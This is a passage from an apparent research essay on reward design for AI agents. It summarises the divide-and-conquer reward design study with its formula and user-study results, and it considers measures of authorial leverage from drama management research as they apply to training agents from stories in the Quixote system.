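The clearest measured saving in time comes from an older study, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), which tested whether people find it easier to design a separate reward for each environment than one reward that works in all of them. With a single reward, a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. To avoid this, the designer considers one environment at a time and a program combines the results.

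To combine them, the program treats each reward as evidence about the reward the designer really has in mind:

P(designed reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · R)

Here R is the true reward earned by the behaviour a designed reward produces in the environment it was written for, and β is the designer's assumed reliability. A candidate true reward becomes more plausible if all the separately designed rewards produce behaviour that scores well under it. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible candidates.

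Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people in a grid world and 60 people who adjusted a simulated robot arm to keep suitable distances from a table, a vase, and a person's head and torso. Participants set the weights with sliders and could see what the robot would do. Averaged over the two experiments, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, was 69.8% lower in new environments.

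The method clearly saved time with five environments, but the saving was not statistically significant with three, seven or nine. Three were probably few enough to handle together, while seven or nine required designing that many separate rewards. The method worked best when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features.

The participants were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which also supplied Quixote's storytellers. Ratner and colleagues required only that they live in the United States and have good approval ratings. This weakens one argument for stories, because it suggests that people without special training can also set reward weights directly if they have sliders and a preview. But the researchers had already chosen the features and showed participants the behaviour that the reward should produce, so participants didn't have to work out what good behaviour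 looks like, which is the part that stories are supposed to help with.

The result is also somewhat encouraging for stories. A storyteller describes one situation at a time, much as these participants did, and may find that easier than stating rules for every situation. Nobody has tested whether storytellers get the same advantage.

Research on interactive fiction suggests ways to measure saved effort without timing anyone. A drama manager is a program that steers an interactive story according to its author's aims. In *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management*, Chen, Nelson and Mateas (2009) asked how complicated a set of hand-written triggers would have to be to do the same job. They used a learning algorithm to derive equivalent triggers from the drama manager's behaviour. They also proposed measuring how much that behaviour changes when the author alters the story, and how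 much the story branches compared with a hand-scripted one of equal quality. By these measures, the drama manager reduced its authors' work.

The same approach would suit Quixote. Researchers could train an agent from stories and then look for the shortest hand-written reward that produces the same behaviour. In Pharmacy World, that reward might be only a few lines long.
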